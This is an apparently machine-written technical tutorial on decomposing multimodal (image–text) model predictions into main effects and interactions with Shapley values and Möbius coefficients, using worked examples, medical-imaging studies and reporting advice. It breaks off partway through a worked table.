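# Splitting Multimodal Model Predictions into Main Effects and Interactions with Shapley and Möbius Decompositions

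## Main effects and interactions in a two-modality prediction

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that computes one output from more than one kind of input, or modality, such as a photograph and a question about it. Images and text are the usual pair, but audio and gene-expression measurements are also modalities. *From large language models to multimodal AI*, a scoping review of generative AI in medicine, distinguishes two designs. Contrastive models such as CLIP place images and texts in a shared space and are used mainly for retrieval and classification. Generative models feed the image into a language model, which writes an answer.

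The score is the number to be explained. It may be a contrastive model's similarity between a picture and a caption, a classifier's probability for a class, or a chatbot's probability for the answer option it picked. Splitting the score means finding how much the image contributes alone, how much the text contributes alone, and how much appears only when the model has both. The first two parts are main effects and the last is an interaction.

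### Why anyone wants the split

A model can do well on image questions while making little or no use of the image. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) gave eight systems 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest radiographs, then swapped the radiographs while keeping the questions fixed. One medical model, LLaVA-Med-7B, answered Yes every time, whichever radiograph it received. A language model that received only the question text scored 55.3% overall and beat two of the five multimodal systems. It scored 91.8% on a block of questions where the finding was always present, though a model that always answers Yes would score 100% on that block.

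Stronger models show a similar pattern. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks and found that four frontier models of late 2025 kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, and it beat the radiologists and every multimodal system they compared it with. They want tests that remove one modality at a time to become routine.

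How much the image matters varies widely by task, though. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) reports that newer models' scores barely change without the image on some spatial tasks but fall by up to 60 percentage points on others. On two radiology question sets, *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025) reports accuracy between 11.5% and 33% from the question text alone. There is therefore no general answer to whether a model uses the image, and someone who has to rely on a particular prediction needs to check whether the model used the image for that prediction.

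Clinical review is an obvious use for this decomposition. Hasić, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Which Modality Decides?*, show a classifier that predicts pneumothorax (air around the lung) although the accompanying report rules it out. Their method attributes 86.8% of the total effect size to the image, 12% to the text and 1.2% to the interaction. This profile is unusual for that model, so they flag the case for human review. The classifier had learned to use a tube visible in the radiograph as a shortcut, and its prediction changes when they edit out the tube-related cue. A large image share directs the reviewer to the image, but it is not in itself an error, since the decisive evidence may be there.

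### Four scores

Take an invented example. A classifier reads a chest radiograph and a clinical note and outputs the probability of pneumonia. Run it four times on the same patient, with each input either present or replaced by some neutral stand-in:

| Inputs present | Score |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.10 |
| image only | 0.30 |
| text only | 0.40 |
| both | 0.90 |

The image alone raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, so its main effect is 0.20. The text alone raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, a main effect of 0.30. If that were the whole story, the score with both inputs would be 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.60. It is 0.90. The missing 0.30 is the interaction:

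0.90 − 0.30 − 0.40 + 0.10 = 0.30

The three terms add up to 0.80, which is the full score minus the score with neither input.

The interaction measures departure from addition and nothing else. Suppose the model were purely additive, so that its score is a constant c plus a function g of the image plus a function h of the text. Write g₁ and h₁ for the values with the real inputs and g₀ and h₀ for the values with the stand-ins. Then the interaction is

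(c + g₁ + h₁) − (c + g₁ + h₀) − (c + g₀ + h₁) + (c + g₀ + h₀) = 0

If the model only sums the outputs of g and h, every term cancels and the interaction is zero, even if g and h are large neural networks. The interaction is positive when the two inputs together raise the score by more than the sum of their separate effects, and negative when they raise it by less, for example when the note repeats what the radiograph already shows.

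The common shortcut of deleting one input and measuring the drop mixes the interaction with each input's main effect. Deleting the image lowers the prediction by 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50, and deleting the text lowers it by 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60. These drops sum to 1.10, more than the 0.80 to be split, because each deletion also removes the interaction, so the sum counts it twice.

### The same table as a game

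The terms "player", "coalition" and "game" come from cooperative game theory, which studies how groups produce and divide a payoff. A player is a unit of input that can be switched on or off. Here the players are the image I and the text T. A coalition is a set of players that are present while all others are absent, so two players form four coalitions: ∅, {I}, {T} and {I, T}. The game is the function v that assigns each coalition its score. The table above gives all of its values, which are v(∅) = 0.10, v({I}) = 0.30, v({T}) = 0.40 and v({I, T}) = 0.90.

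A player's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins a coalition. This change depends on which players are already in the coalition. The image adds 0.20 to the empty coalition but 0.50 when the text is present. The difference, 0.30, is again the interaction. The text gives the same difference, because it adds 0.30 alone and 0.60 when the image is present.

The discrete derivative generalises this. For two players i and j, in a context C of other players who are already present, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, write it as

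Δᵢⱼ(C) = v(C ∪ {i, j}) − v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C ∪ {j}) + v(C)

The discrete derivative of a pair of players i and j is zero whenever i adds the same amount with or without j. In general, the discrete derivative of a set S in context C is the sum, over every subset L of S, of (−1)^(|S|−|L|) · v(C ∪ L), where |S| is the number of players in S, so the signs alternate with the size of L. With only two modalities, the pair's only possible context is the empty one, where its discrete derivative is its Möbius coefficient. With a third modality, such as laboratory results, the image–text pair has two contexts, one without the laboratory results and one with them, and the interaction may differ between the two. Interaction indices differ mostly in how they combine such contexts.

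### The Shapley value

Many explanation methods report one number per player, and the usual choice is the Shapley value. Let the players arrive one at a time in random order, and credit each with its marginal contribution on arrival. The Shapley value is the average credit over all orders. For a set N of n players,

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every coalition S that excludes i. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i.

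With two players there are two orders. The image arrives first in one and adds 0.20, and second in the other, where it adds 0.50:

φ(I) = ½ · 0.20 + ½ · 0.50 = 0.35
φ(T) = ½ · 0.30 + ½ · 0.60 = 0.45

The appeal of the method rests on a uniqueness theorem. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- Efficiency: the values sum to v(N) − v(∅), here 0.80.
- Symmetry: two players that contribute equally to every coalition receive equal values.
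- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, its values are the sums of theirs, and multiplying a game by a constant multiplies its values by the same constant.
- Dummy: a player that never changes the score receives zero. The radiograph is a dummy for LLaVA-Med-7B if the score is simply 1 for Yes and 0 for No.

The two-player example shows why the axioms allow only one attribution. The game is the sum of four simpler games. The first has value 0.10 for every coalition, including the empty one, so both players are dummies and get nothing. The second has value 0.20 whenever the image is present. The text is a dummy in this game, so by efficiency the image gets the full 0.20. The third has value 0.30 whenever the text is present, and the text gets all of it for the same reason. The fourth has value 0.30 only when both are present. The players are interchangeable in this game, so symmetry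 and efficiency give each 0.15. By linearity, the image gets 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 in total and the text gets 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.45.

The interaction is lost in that last step. Hasić and colleagues point out that each modality's Shapley value is its main effect plus half the interaction, so the two Shapley values alone are not enough to recover the two main effects and the interaction. The four games below all have v(∅) = 0.10, v({I, T}) = 0.90 and Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.45.

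| Model | v({I}) | v({T}) | Image main effect | Text main effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Purely additive | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Image useless without the text | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Overlapping evidence | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.30 |

A clinician would want to treat these models very differently. In the third row, the radiograph affects the prediction only when the note is also present. In the fourth, either input alone is nearly enough. Shapley values of 0.35 and 0.45 are a defensible way to share credit fairly in every row, but because they are the same in every row, they can't show by themselves whether the model combines its inputs.

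### Where the ideas come from

Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953 to assess what a player can expect from a game. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three original axioms, the first of which combines efficiency and the dummy property, which are separate in the modern list of four. In *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), Shapley described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". John Harsanyi's dividends, which reached their familiar form in Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, assign each coalition the surplus that its smaller subsets do not explain. Dividing every dividend equally among a coalition's members gives the Shapley value. Computing dividends from coalition scores is a special case of Möbius inversion, for which the mathematician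 Gian-Carlo Rota set out a general theory in 1964, so a Harsanyi dividend is also called a Möbius coefficient. Roubens and Grabisch (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, then extended the Shapley value beyond single players by giving axioms for interaction within coalitions of any size. Machine-learning researchers applied these ideas by treating the model as the game and its input features as the players, and Dhamdhere and colleagues proposed an interaction index for explaining individual predictions.

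### One prediction or a whole dataset

The pneumonia table describes the prediction for one patient. The same arithmetic works when v is a summary over many inputs, such as accuracy, but the effects then describe that summary instead of a single prediction. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025) distinguish a local game, whose score is the prediction for one input, from two global games. One global game uses the variance of the model's predictions across inputs as its score, and the other uses the negative of the model's expected loss.

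*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly all the numbers needed for a real dataset-level example. GPT-4V Turbo, an early multimodal model, answered 945 diagnostic puzzles from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with five answer options. Its accuracy was 37% with the image only, 48% with the text only and 63% with both. If we take random guessing, 20%, as the score with neither input, the main effects are 17 points for the image and 28 for the text, and the interaction is 63 − 37 − 48 + 20 = −2 points. Each measured accuracy has a confidence interval of about ±3 points, so the interaction is indistinguishable from zero.

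This result does not show that the model never combined image and text, for two reasons. First, the 20% score with neither input is an assumption. Buckley and colleagues counted refusals as wrong answers, and a model given neither image nor text might well refuse every time, which would make that score 0% and the interaction −22. Second, averaging can hide interactions. If a dataset's score is the mean of its single-input scores, linearity makes its interaction the mean of the single-input interactions, so a patient at +0.30 cancels a patient at −0.30. In these puzzles, the balance between modalities did shift from case to case. With both inputs, the model did about as well as with the image alone when the text was uninformative, about as well as with the text alone when the text was very informative, and better than with either alone in between.

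The variance game avoids the cancellation. Fumagalli and colleagues show that when the features are statistically independent, the game's Möbius coefficient for a pair is the variance of the pair's interaction effect across inputs, so effects of +0.30 and −0.30 both contribute. But the variance discards the sign of the effect, so a large value doesn't show whether the inputs reinforced or duplicated each other.

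### Whole modalities or their parts

The players can be whole modalities or smaller units, such as image patches and text tokens (words or pieces of words), and the choice changes what the terms mean. In a note that says "no pneumothorax", the effect of "no" depends on the word after it. If the players are words, this dependence appears as an interaction, as Dhamdhere and colleagues expect for "not" and "good" in a sentiment model. If the whole note is one player, the dependence is part of the text's main effect. The main effect of the text therefore means everything the note contributes without the image, however complex the processing within the note. Only terms that include at least one patch and at least one word are interactions between modalities.

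Treating each modality as a single player is enough to test whether the image mattered, but not to locate the tube in the radiograph that misled the pneumothorax classifier. That requires dividing the image into regions or generating edited versions of it, as Hasić and colleagues do. Dividing the input into more players requires more runs of the model, because each added player doubles the number of coalitions. Two modalities take four runs, while a total of forty patches and words would take about 1.1 trillion.

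## Choosing the players, the score and the reference for a missing input

Filling in a table of coalition scores requires three choices: which units of input count as players, which number v returns, and what the model receives in place of an absent player. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) shows that a wide range of attribution methods, including several not designed with game theory in mind, can be described by the score, the replacement for absent players, and a rule for summarising the results. Changing the players, the score or the replacement can create or remove an interaction even if the model stays the same.

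### Players

Suppose the score for the earlier note that says "no pneumothorax" is a model's log-odds for pneumothorax, ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 when the probability p is one half. The score is 0 with neither word, 0 with "no" alone, +2 with "pneumothorax" alone and −2 with both. If each word is a player, the interaction is −2 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −4. If the phrase is one player, there is only a main effect of −2.

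*MultiSHAP* (2025) divides the inputs more finely, treating each square image patch and each text token as a player in a single set. A 224 by 224 pixel image with patches 32 pixels wide gives 49 patches, so with a ten-token caption there are 59 players and 490 patch–token pairs. Patch size also affects what counts as an interaction. If a model's prediction depends on seeing both ends of a tube, and the ends fall in different patches, those two patches interact. If one larger patch contains both ends, the same effect is a main effect.

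Part of the input is usually kept in every coalition rather than treated as a player. A chatbot needs a question to answer, so the question normally stays in and the text player is only the case description. The model's score with the question alone is then v(∅), which is not included in any reported effect.

Players can also be divided by time. *IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) studies OpenVLA-OFT, a policy that controls a robot's movements using four modalities: a wrist camera, a camera watching the scene, the robot's readings of its own position, and a written instruction. For each of 30 simulated tasks, Kim and Park take one successful run and divide it into three to six phases at the points where the robot's movements change. Each player is one modality in one phase, such as the wrist camera in phase 2, which makes 12 to 24 players. The score is the probability that the robot completes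 the task when the whole episode is re-run with the absent players' inputs replaced. A camera that is "present" in a phase supplies live images from the re-run, which reflect the effects of any earlier replacements, rather than frames from the original run.

In 25 of the 30 tasks, the modality with the largest Shapley value changed from one phase to the next at least once. An analysis with one player per modality can't show this, and it would count any interaction between the early and late wrist camera as part of a single main effect. The finer division also identifies important inputs somewhat better. When Kim and Park replaced the modality that each analysis ranked first, success fell by 0.948 with their phases, 0.931 with phases of equal length and 0.915 with one player per modality.

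Their interaction results need more careful interpretation. Among pairs of blocks with a negative interaction, the later block adds 0.082 to the success rate when the early block is missing and 0.025 when it is present, a ratio of 3.3. But selecting such pairs largely guarantees this result, because a negative interaction means roughly that the later block adds less when the early block is present. The re-test on fresh coalitions is better evidence. There, the strongest positive pairs averaged +0.182, the strongest negative pairs −0.066 and the control pairs +0.006. All these results come from one policy in simulation, with phases taken from a single successful run per task.

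### The scale of the score

Suppose the log-odds start at 0 and image and text each add 2, so the model is additive in log-odds. The table shows the same four outputs as probabilities and as log-risk, the logarithm of the probability.

| Inputs present | Log-odds | Probability | Log-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0.500 | −0.693 |
| image only | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| text only | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
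| both | 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 |
| **Interaction** | **0** | **−0.280** | **−0.457** |

The negative interaction in probability comes from the ceiling at 1. Either input alone takes the probability most of the way to 1, which leaves little for the other to add. If the log-odds start at −4 instead, with the same two contributions of 2, the probabilities become 0.018, 0.119, 0.119 and 0.500. The interaction is then +0.28 in probability, but still −0.46 in log-risk and 0 in log-odds. So the same additive model can have a positive, negative or zero interaction, depending only on the units.

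In the pneumonia example from the previous section, the sign of the interaction also depends on the scale. The probabilities of 0.10, 0.30, 0.40 and 0.90 give an interaction of +0.30 in probability and +1.25 in log-odds, but −0.29 in log-risk. The log-risk interaction is negative because that scale compares ratios. The image alone triples the probability and the text alone quadruples it, so zero interaction would require a twelvefold increase, to an impossible probability of 1.2, and the actual increase is only ninefold.

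Statisticians have long known this, and recent papers still explain it. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) defines the absence of interaction separately for differences, log-risk and log-odds. *BELIEF in Dependence* (2022) shows that a regression model written with only main effects can still impose interactions on the outcome, and that logistic and probit models impose different ones. A probit model converts its score to a probability with the cumulative normal curve. In probit units, the four probabilities in the table have an interaction of −0.26. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), on models of social networks, distinguishes a "conceptual" interaction, which is a term in the function that drives the choice, from other reasons for a nonzero second difference on the probability scale.

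A score that records only the final answer distorts the split even more. Let the log-odds start at −3, with two contributions of 2 again, and let v be 1 if the model answers Yes and 0 otherwise. The log-odds are −3 with neither input, −1 with either one alone and +1 with both, so the scores are 0, 0, 0 and 1. Both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 1, although the model only added the two contributions. Kim and Park's success rate is an average of such zeros and ones, so some of the complementarity between blocks may come from the threshold between failing and finishing a task.

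With more than two classes, log-odds can show an interaction even when every logit is additive. A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and the log-odds of a class are its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other logits. Suppose three diagnoses all start with logit 0. The image lowers the first rival's logit to −4, and the text lowers the second rival's to −4. The logits are additive, but the log-odds of the remaining diagnosis go from −0.69 with neither input to −0.02 with either one and 3.31 with both, an interaction of +2.65. This happens because each input rules out only one rival, and the remaining diagnosis becomes likely only when both are ruled out. This can reasonably be called combining evidence, although the network adds up its inputs separately for each class.

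*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) compares the two main scales for logit and probit models, the underlying score and the probability. The score is linear in the inputs and easy to explain, but people in research and industry mostly read the probability. Log-odds seem the better default for judging whether a model combines its modalities, since they remove the ceiling and floor of the probability scale. Probability is the right scale for describing what a clinician would see change on the screen. Both come from the same runs, so there is little reason to report only one. People can also end up using log-risk by accident, because language models typically return log-probabilities, and anyone who decomposes these directly is working in log-risk.

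### Baseline, marginal and conditional references

Most models can't run with part of the input missing, so something has to replace an absent player's part. Fumagalli and colleagues define three kinds of replacement. In what follows, F is the model, x is the actual input and x_S is the part of x that belongs to the players in S.

- Baseline replacement fills the gap with a fixed stand-in b, such as a grey image or an empty string: v(S) = F(x_S, b).
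- Marginal replacement fills it with values from the data, drawn without regard to what is present, and averages the results: v(S) = E[F(x_S, X_absent)]. Many authors call this "interventional".
- Conditional replacement draws only from cases that agree with what is present: v(S) = E[F(X) | X_S = x_S].

The choice of baseline alone can change everything. Let the model multiply two inputs, F = x₁x₂, and explain its output at (1, 1):

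| Reference | v(∅) | v({1}) | v({2}) | v({1, 2}) | Main effects | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 2) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 and 0 | −1 |

With the reference (b₁, b₂), the interaction equals (1 − b₁)(1 − b₂), so it approaches zero as either reference value approaches the real input. With (0, 0), the output is entirely interaction. With (0.5, 0.5), interaction accounts for a third of the change in output, and with (0, 2) it is negative.

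Zero is not inherently neutral. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives two equivalent linear models that differ only in whether 0 or 1 codes for "male". With an all-zeros baseline, being male has an attribution of 0 in one model and −10 in the other, for the same person and prediction. Images have the same problem. Air looks dark on a radiograph, so a chest model may respond to a black patch over the lung as if it were a finding.

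When the notes are missing, marginal replacement pairs this patient's radiograph with the notes of other patients and averages the scores, so it doesn't rely on a single stand-in. When both inputs are missing (the empty coalition), the replacement image and note can come from the same patient or from two different ones, and this choice changes the interaction. In the product model, if the inputs each have mean 0 and variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5, matched draws give v(∅) = 0.5 and an interaction of 1.5, while separate draws give v(∅) = 0 and an interaction of 1. The terminology is inconsistent: *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) uses "joint-marginal" for separate draws, the variant that analysts in its study rated clearest, while Fumagalli and colleagues use "joint marginal distribution" for values drawn together.

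Conditional replacement keeps the inputs realistic, but it brings the data's correlations into the explanation. Let the model be purely additive, F = x₁ + x₂, with the same means and variances and a correlation of ρ, jointly normal. At (1, 1), knowing that x₁ is 1 makes the expected value of x₂ equal to ρ, so v({1}) = 1 + ρ. By the same reasoning v({2}) = 1 + ρ, while v(∅) = 0 and v({1, 2}) = 2. The interaction is

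2 − (1 + ρ) − (1 + ρ) + 0 = −2ρ

That is −1 at ρ = 0.5 and −1.8 at ρ = 0.9, even though the model has no interaction term. Baseline and marginal replacement both give 0 here.

Images and their captions are about as correlated as inputs get. Imagine a dataset in which half the pictures show dogs, half show cats and every caption is right. A model gives one point for a dog in the picture and one for "dog" in the caption. On a dog picture, conditional replacement gives v(∅) = 1 and a score of 2 for each of the other three coalitions, because either input reveals the other. The main effects are 1 and 1 and the interaction is −1. This interaction is a fact about the captions, which repeat what the pictures show. (Synergy and redundancy in the data are a subject of their own, which a later section takes up.)

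The problem is worse if the model ignores the picture and gives one point for "dog" in the caption. The conditional scores are then 0.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the picture has a main effect of 0.5, the same as the caption's. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, warned that some versions of the Shapley value credit features the model never uses, and argued that the variety of versions makes the uniqueness theorem meaningless as a justification. Calling it meaningless seems too strong, because the theorem still holds once someone has chosen the game, although it doesn't help them choose it.

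Fumagalli and colleagues also tested this on a model that used only three of four equally correlated inputs. At a correlation of 0.9, conditional replacement gave the unused input as large an effect on its own as each of the other three. They prove that conditional replacement agrees with marginal replacement if the inputs are independent, and that marginal replacement agrees with baseline replacement at the mean if the model is linear.

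A decomposition can account for correlated inputs without treating their correlation as an interaction in the model. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) uses one that requires each interaction term to be uncorrelated with every function of fewer of its inputs, and derives a closed form for categorical inputs. An additive model meets this requirement with an interaction of zero, however correlated its inputs are. However, the decomposition is unique only if every combination of inputs can occur. In the dog-and-cat dataset, a dog picture never comes with a cat caption, so the data can't distinguish a model that uses only the picture from one that uses only the caption. Solving the full system is also practical only up to about ten thousand input combinations, which excludes photographs.

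Conditional replacement seems like the wrong tool for checking whether a model used the image, because it can attribute an effect to the image even when the model never received one. It is better suited to measuring how much learning the image would change one's expectation of the output. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a widely used tool for decision-tree models, use marginal replacement by default. When inputs are correlated, however, marginal replacement gives the model combinations of inputs that were absent from its training data.

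### Inputs unlike the training data

A brain scan with patches masked out is an unusual input for a classifier. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) blacked out irrelevant patches of a scan, and the model's prediction changed from "tumor" to "healthy" even though the tumour was still visible. Masking systematically pushed predictions towards one class. Researchers call this missingness bias, and they measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on clean inputs.

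An artefact of this kind can appear entirely in the interaction. In the earlier additive model, with log-odds of 0, 2, 2 and 4, if masking one input or both lowers the log-odds by 1 in total, the scores become −1, 1, 1 and 4. Both main effects are still 2, but the interaction is now 4 − 1 − 1 − 1 = +1. If each masked input lowered the log-odds by 1 separately, the scores would be −2, 1, 1 and 4, so both main effects would be 3 and there would be no interaction. Nobody knows in advance which pattern a given model follows.

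One can replace the missing input with realistic content, retrain the model on masked inputs, or change its architecture so that it accepts missing parts, but these remedies all have drawbacks. Sridhar and colleagues found that native support for missing values made the bias worse on two of the three tabular datasets they tried. Their own remedy leaves the model unchanged and fits a linear correction to its output logits, so that predictions on masked inputs match those on clean ones. It consistently reduced the bias, often by more than retraining did.

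This correction is awkward for measuring interactions because it pulls the score on a masked input towards the score on the full input, and the gap between those scores is what we want to explain. It may therefore remove some real dependence on the masked part along with the artefact. The recommended version also fits a separate correction for each fraction of masked input, so coalitions of different sizes are corrected by different functions. A milder option, used by the FIxLIP method for image–text models, is to give more weight to coalitions with little masking.

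Leaving an input out altogether is easy with a chatbot, but it isn't neutral either. Asadi and colleagues asked frontier models about images without attaching them, and the models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add to prompts, most models did so 90–100% of the time. The medical images they invented tended to show disease. The models' accuracy dropped markedly when they were told in the prompt that there was no image and asked to guess. So "text only" covers at least two conditions with different scores, and a difference in v({T}) directly changes both the text's main effect and the interaction.

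Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, sensibly remove the missing input from both the message and the task description, so the prompt never mentions something the model can't see. They tested ten models on films with a poster and a plot summary, and restoring whichever was missing changed the predicted genres for a median of 70.1% of films. The figure is high partly because any change to the set of genres counts. Their main result is that the models rarely predicted such changes. Before the missing input was restored, each model had to predict the answer it would then give, and the median rate of predicted changes was at most 9.6% on any task. So asking a model which modality matters can't replace running it on each coalition of inputs.

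### Counterfactual Modality Attribution

Counterfactual Modality Attribution (CMA), the method behind the pneumothorax case in the previous section, replaces the grey square with a generated alternative. Hasić and colleagues look for small, realistic edits to the image and the text that change the classifier's prediction, and use the edited pair as the reference.

1. Fix the class that the model predicted. It stays the same throughout.
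2. Let two generative models propose edits. The image model adds noise to all or part of the picture and then removes it, and the text model masks sentences or lines and refills them. The classifier's scores decide which candidates survive, so the method needs no access to the classifier's internals.
3. Accept a candidate if the predicted class changes and the new class persists when the image model adds noise to the edited picture and reconstructs it several times.
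4. Keep a few accepted candidates, with a preference for those close to the original.
5. For each one, score four combinations: both originals, the original image with the edited text, the edited image with the original text, and both edited.
6. Average each of the four scores over the references, and compute the two main effects and the interaction.

The score is the log-odds of the fixed class against all the others. For display, Hasić and colleagues divide the absolute size of each term by the sum of the three absolute sizes, which gives percentages such as the 86.8% for the pneumothorax image. These percentages omit the signs, so main effects of 0.20 and 0.30 with an interaction of either +0.30 or −0.30 come out as 25%, 37.5% and 37.5%.

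One test of CMA used two classifiers for which the right answer was known. Each input paired a picture of a coloured digit with a short text record containing another number. One classifier predicted the digit in the picture, and the other predicted the number in the text. CMA assigned 87.7% to the image for the first classifier and 88.5% to the text for the second, and it ranked the right modality first on every input. InterSHAP, an earlier method that also separates out the interaction, was just as reliable, with 91.2% and 91.9%. KernelSHAP, a standard estimator of Shapley values, assigned 51.6% to the image for the classifier that reads the text. The test checks only which modality comes first, so it can't establish whether the remaining 7% or so of interaction is real.

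A second set of tests used planted shortcuts. In one, a small corner marker indicated the digit 0 in 2% of the pictures. In another, a "Site:" line in the text indicated the class in 2% of inputs. In a third, a hospital's mark burned into chest radiographs from the OpenI collection indicated "abnormal" in 6% of 2,182 studies. Hasić and colleagues compared each prediction's three signed terms with those of a reference population and flagged the unusual ones. On OpenI, the text normally received 71.7% of the attribution, but the image received 77.7% when the model followed the hospital mark.

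They measure detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen shortcut case looks more unusual than a randomly chosen clean one. CMA scored 0.987 on the digits and 1.000 on OpenI, while InterSHAP scored 0.985 and 1.000, so the generated references barely improved detection. The samples were very small, with at most 15 inputs per group for the digits and 10 for OpenI, so the perfect OpenI scores are weaker evidence than they look. At the review threshold that raised no false alarms, CMA caught every image shortcut but only 73.8% of the text shortcuts.

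The main gain is in finding the shortcut within the image. The edited region and the planted mark overlapped in 0.97 of their combined area on the digits and 0.84 on the radiographs, compared with 0.56 and 0.15 for the best of the other methods. A reviewer who sees the prediction change to "normal" when the hospital mark is edited out of a radiograph can tell that the prediction depended on the mark, which a percentage can't show.

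CMA also works through a commercial interface, as long as the interface returns probabilities for the answer options. On 47 dermatology cases with the model Qwen3.8 Omni Flash, the text's share rose from 29.8% for the shortest case descriptions to 52.7% for the longest, and the image's share fell from 41.8% to 16.1%. Another test corrupted one modality step by step, and that modality's share fell to zero. The final zero proves little, because a fully corrupted input is the same in all four combinations, so its terms are zero by construction.

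An accepted reference may change only one of the two inputs. If the search flips the prediction by editing the image alone, the reference keeps the original text, so the text's main effect and the interaction are both exactly zero for that reference. A small text share may therefore mean that the text hardly matters, or that an edit that flips the prediction was easier to find in the image. Each reference is also meant to be realistic as a pair, but the two mixed combinations join an original input to an edited one without checking that they belong together. Strange inputs are therefore still a problem, though a smaller one than with grey squares.

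Hasić and colleagues list several limits of their method. It depends on good generative models for the domain, and an edit that flips the prediction and looks similar to the original may still make no clinical sense. Most of the evidence comes from classifiers with planted shortcuts. The screening would miss a shortcut that the model uses all the time, because it would look typical. The thresholds for review are empirical and do not guarantee a false-alarm rate. Generating the references takes 45 to 71 seconds per input on one graphics processor, so the method suits an audit after the fact better than live use.

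### What to state so that others can reproduce the numbers

In a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a ten-item reporting checklist. For a split into main effects and interactions, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Players.** What each player is and how the authors cut the input: patch size, tokeniser, phase boundaries. Also everything that stays present in every coalition, with the full wording of the prompt.
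- **Score.** Which class or answer it refers to, whether that class stays fixed across coalitions, and the scale. For a chatbot, also how a refusal counts.
- **Reference.** The exact stand-in, down to the pixel value or mask token, or whether the input and its mention in the prompt were deleted. For marginal replacement, the source and number of samples, and whether absent inputs came from the same case. For generated references, the generator, the acceptance rule, the number kept and the share of failed searches.
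- **Order of averaging.** Converting to log-odds and then averaging over references differs from averaging first. Probabilities of 0.50 and 0.98 have a mean log-odds of 1.95, but their mean probability of 0.74 has a log-odds of 1.05.
- **A second reference.** Kim and Park repeated their analysis with average, grey, blurred and noisy inputs. The rankings of the blocks agreed fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.73 and 0.82, while the sizes of the effects depended on the replacement, so they rely on the rankings.
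- **The coalition scores themselves.** With two modalities there are only four, and anyone who has them for each reference can recompute the split on another scale without running the model again.

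## Computing the Möbius decomposition

Once the players, score and reference are settled, the model's behaviour is a table with one score per coalition. The Möbius transform turns this table into one coefficient per coalition. For a set of players S,

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) · v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, including the empty set and S itself. For two players this is the arithmetic of the pneumonia example.

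The inverse needs only addition:

v(T) = Σ m(S)

where the sum now runs over every subset S of T. A coalition's score is therefore the sum of the coefficients of all sets whose members are all present.

### Why the decomposition is exact and unique

Substituting the formula for m(S) into the inverse shows that it returns the original scores. The score v(L) of each smaller coalition L appears once for every set S between L and T, with a sign that depends on the size of S. For any player in T but not in L, these sets form pairs that differ only in that player. The two terms in each pair have opposite signs and cancel, so only v(T) remains.

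Only one set of Möbius coefficients can reproduce the table of scores, because the inverse formula can be solved one coalition at a time, starting from the smallest. The empty coalition's score fixes m(∅). Each single player's score then fixes that player's coefficient, each pair's score fixes that pair's coefficient, and so on, with exactly one new unknown at each step.

*FAITH-SHAP* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) states the same fact in terms of unanimity games. The unanimity game for a set R has value 1 if all of R is present and 0 otherwise. These games form a basis, so any game can be written as a weighted sum of them in exactly one way, and the weights are the Möbius coefficients. The four games used earlier to derive the Shapley values in the pneumonia example were unanimity games with weights 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.30.

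"Exact" refers to the table of scores. If a grey square misleads the model, the coefficients reproduce the misleading scores just as exactly.

### A fast algorithm, worked on three modalities

Suppose a model scores a video clip from its image I, its text T and its audio A. The scores are in the second column below. The fast algorithm takes the players one at a time. For each player, it goes through every coalition that contains the player and subtracts from its entry the current entry for the same coalition without that player.

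| Coalition | Score v | After image | After text | After audio: m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | **0.30** |
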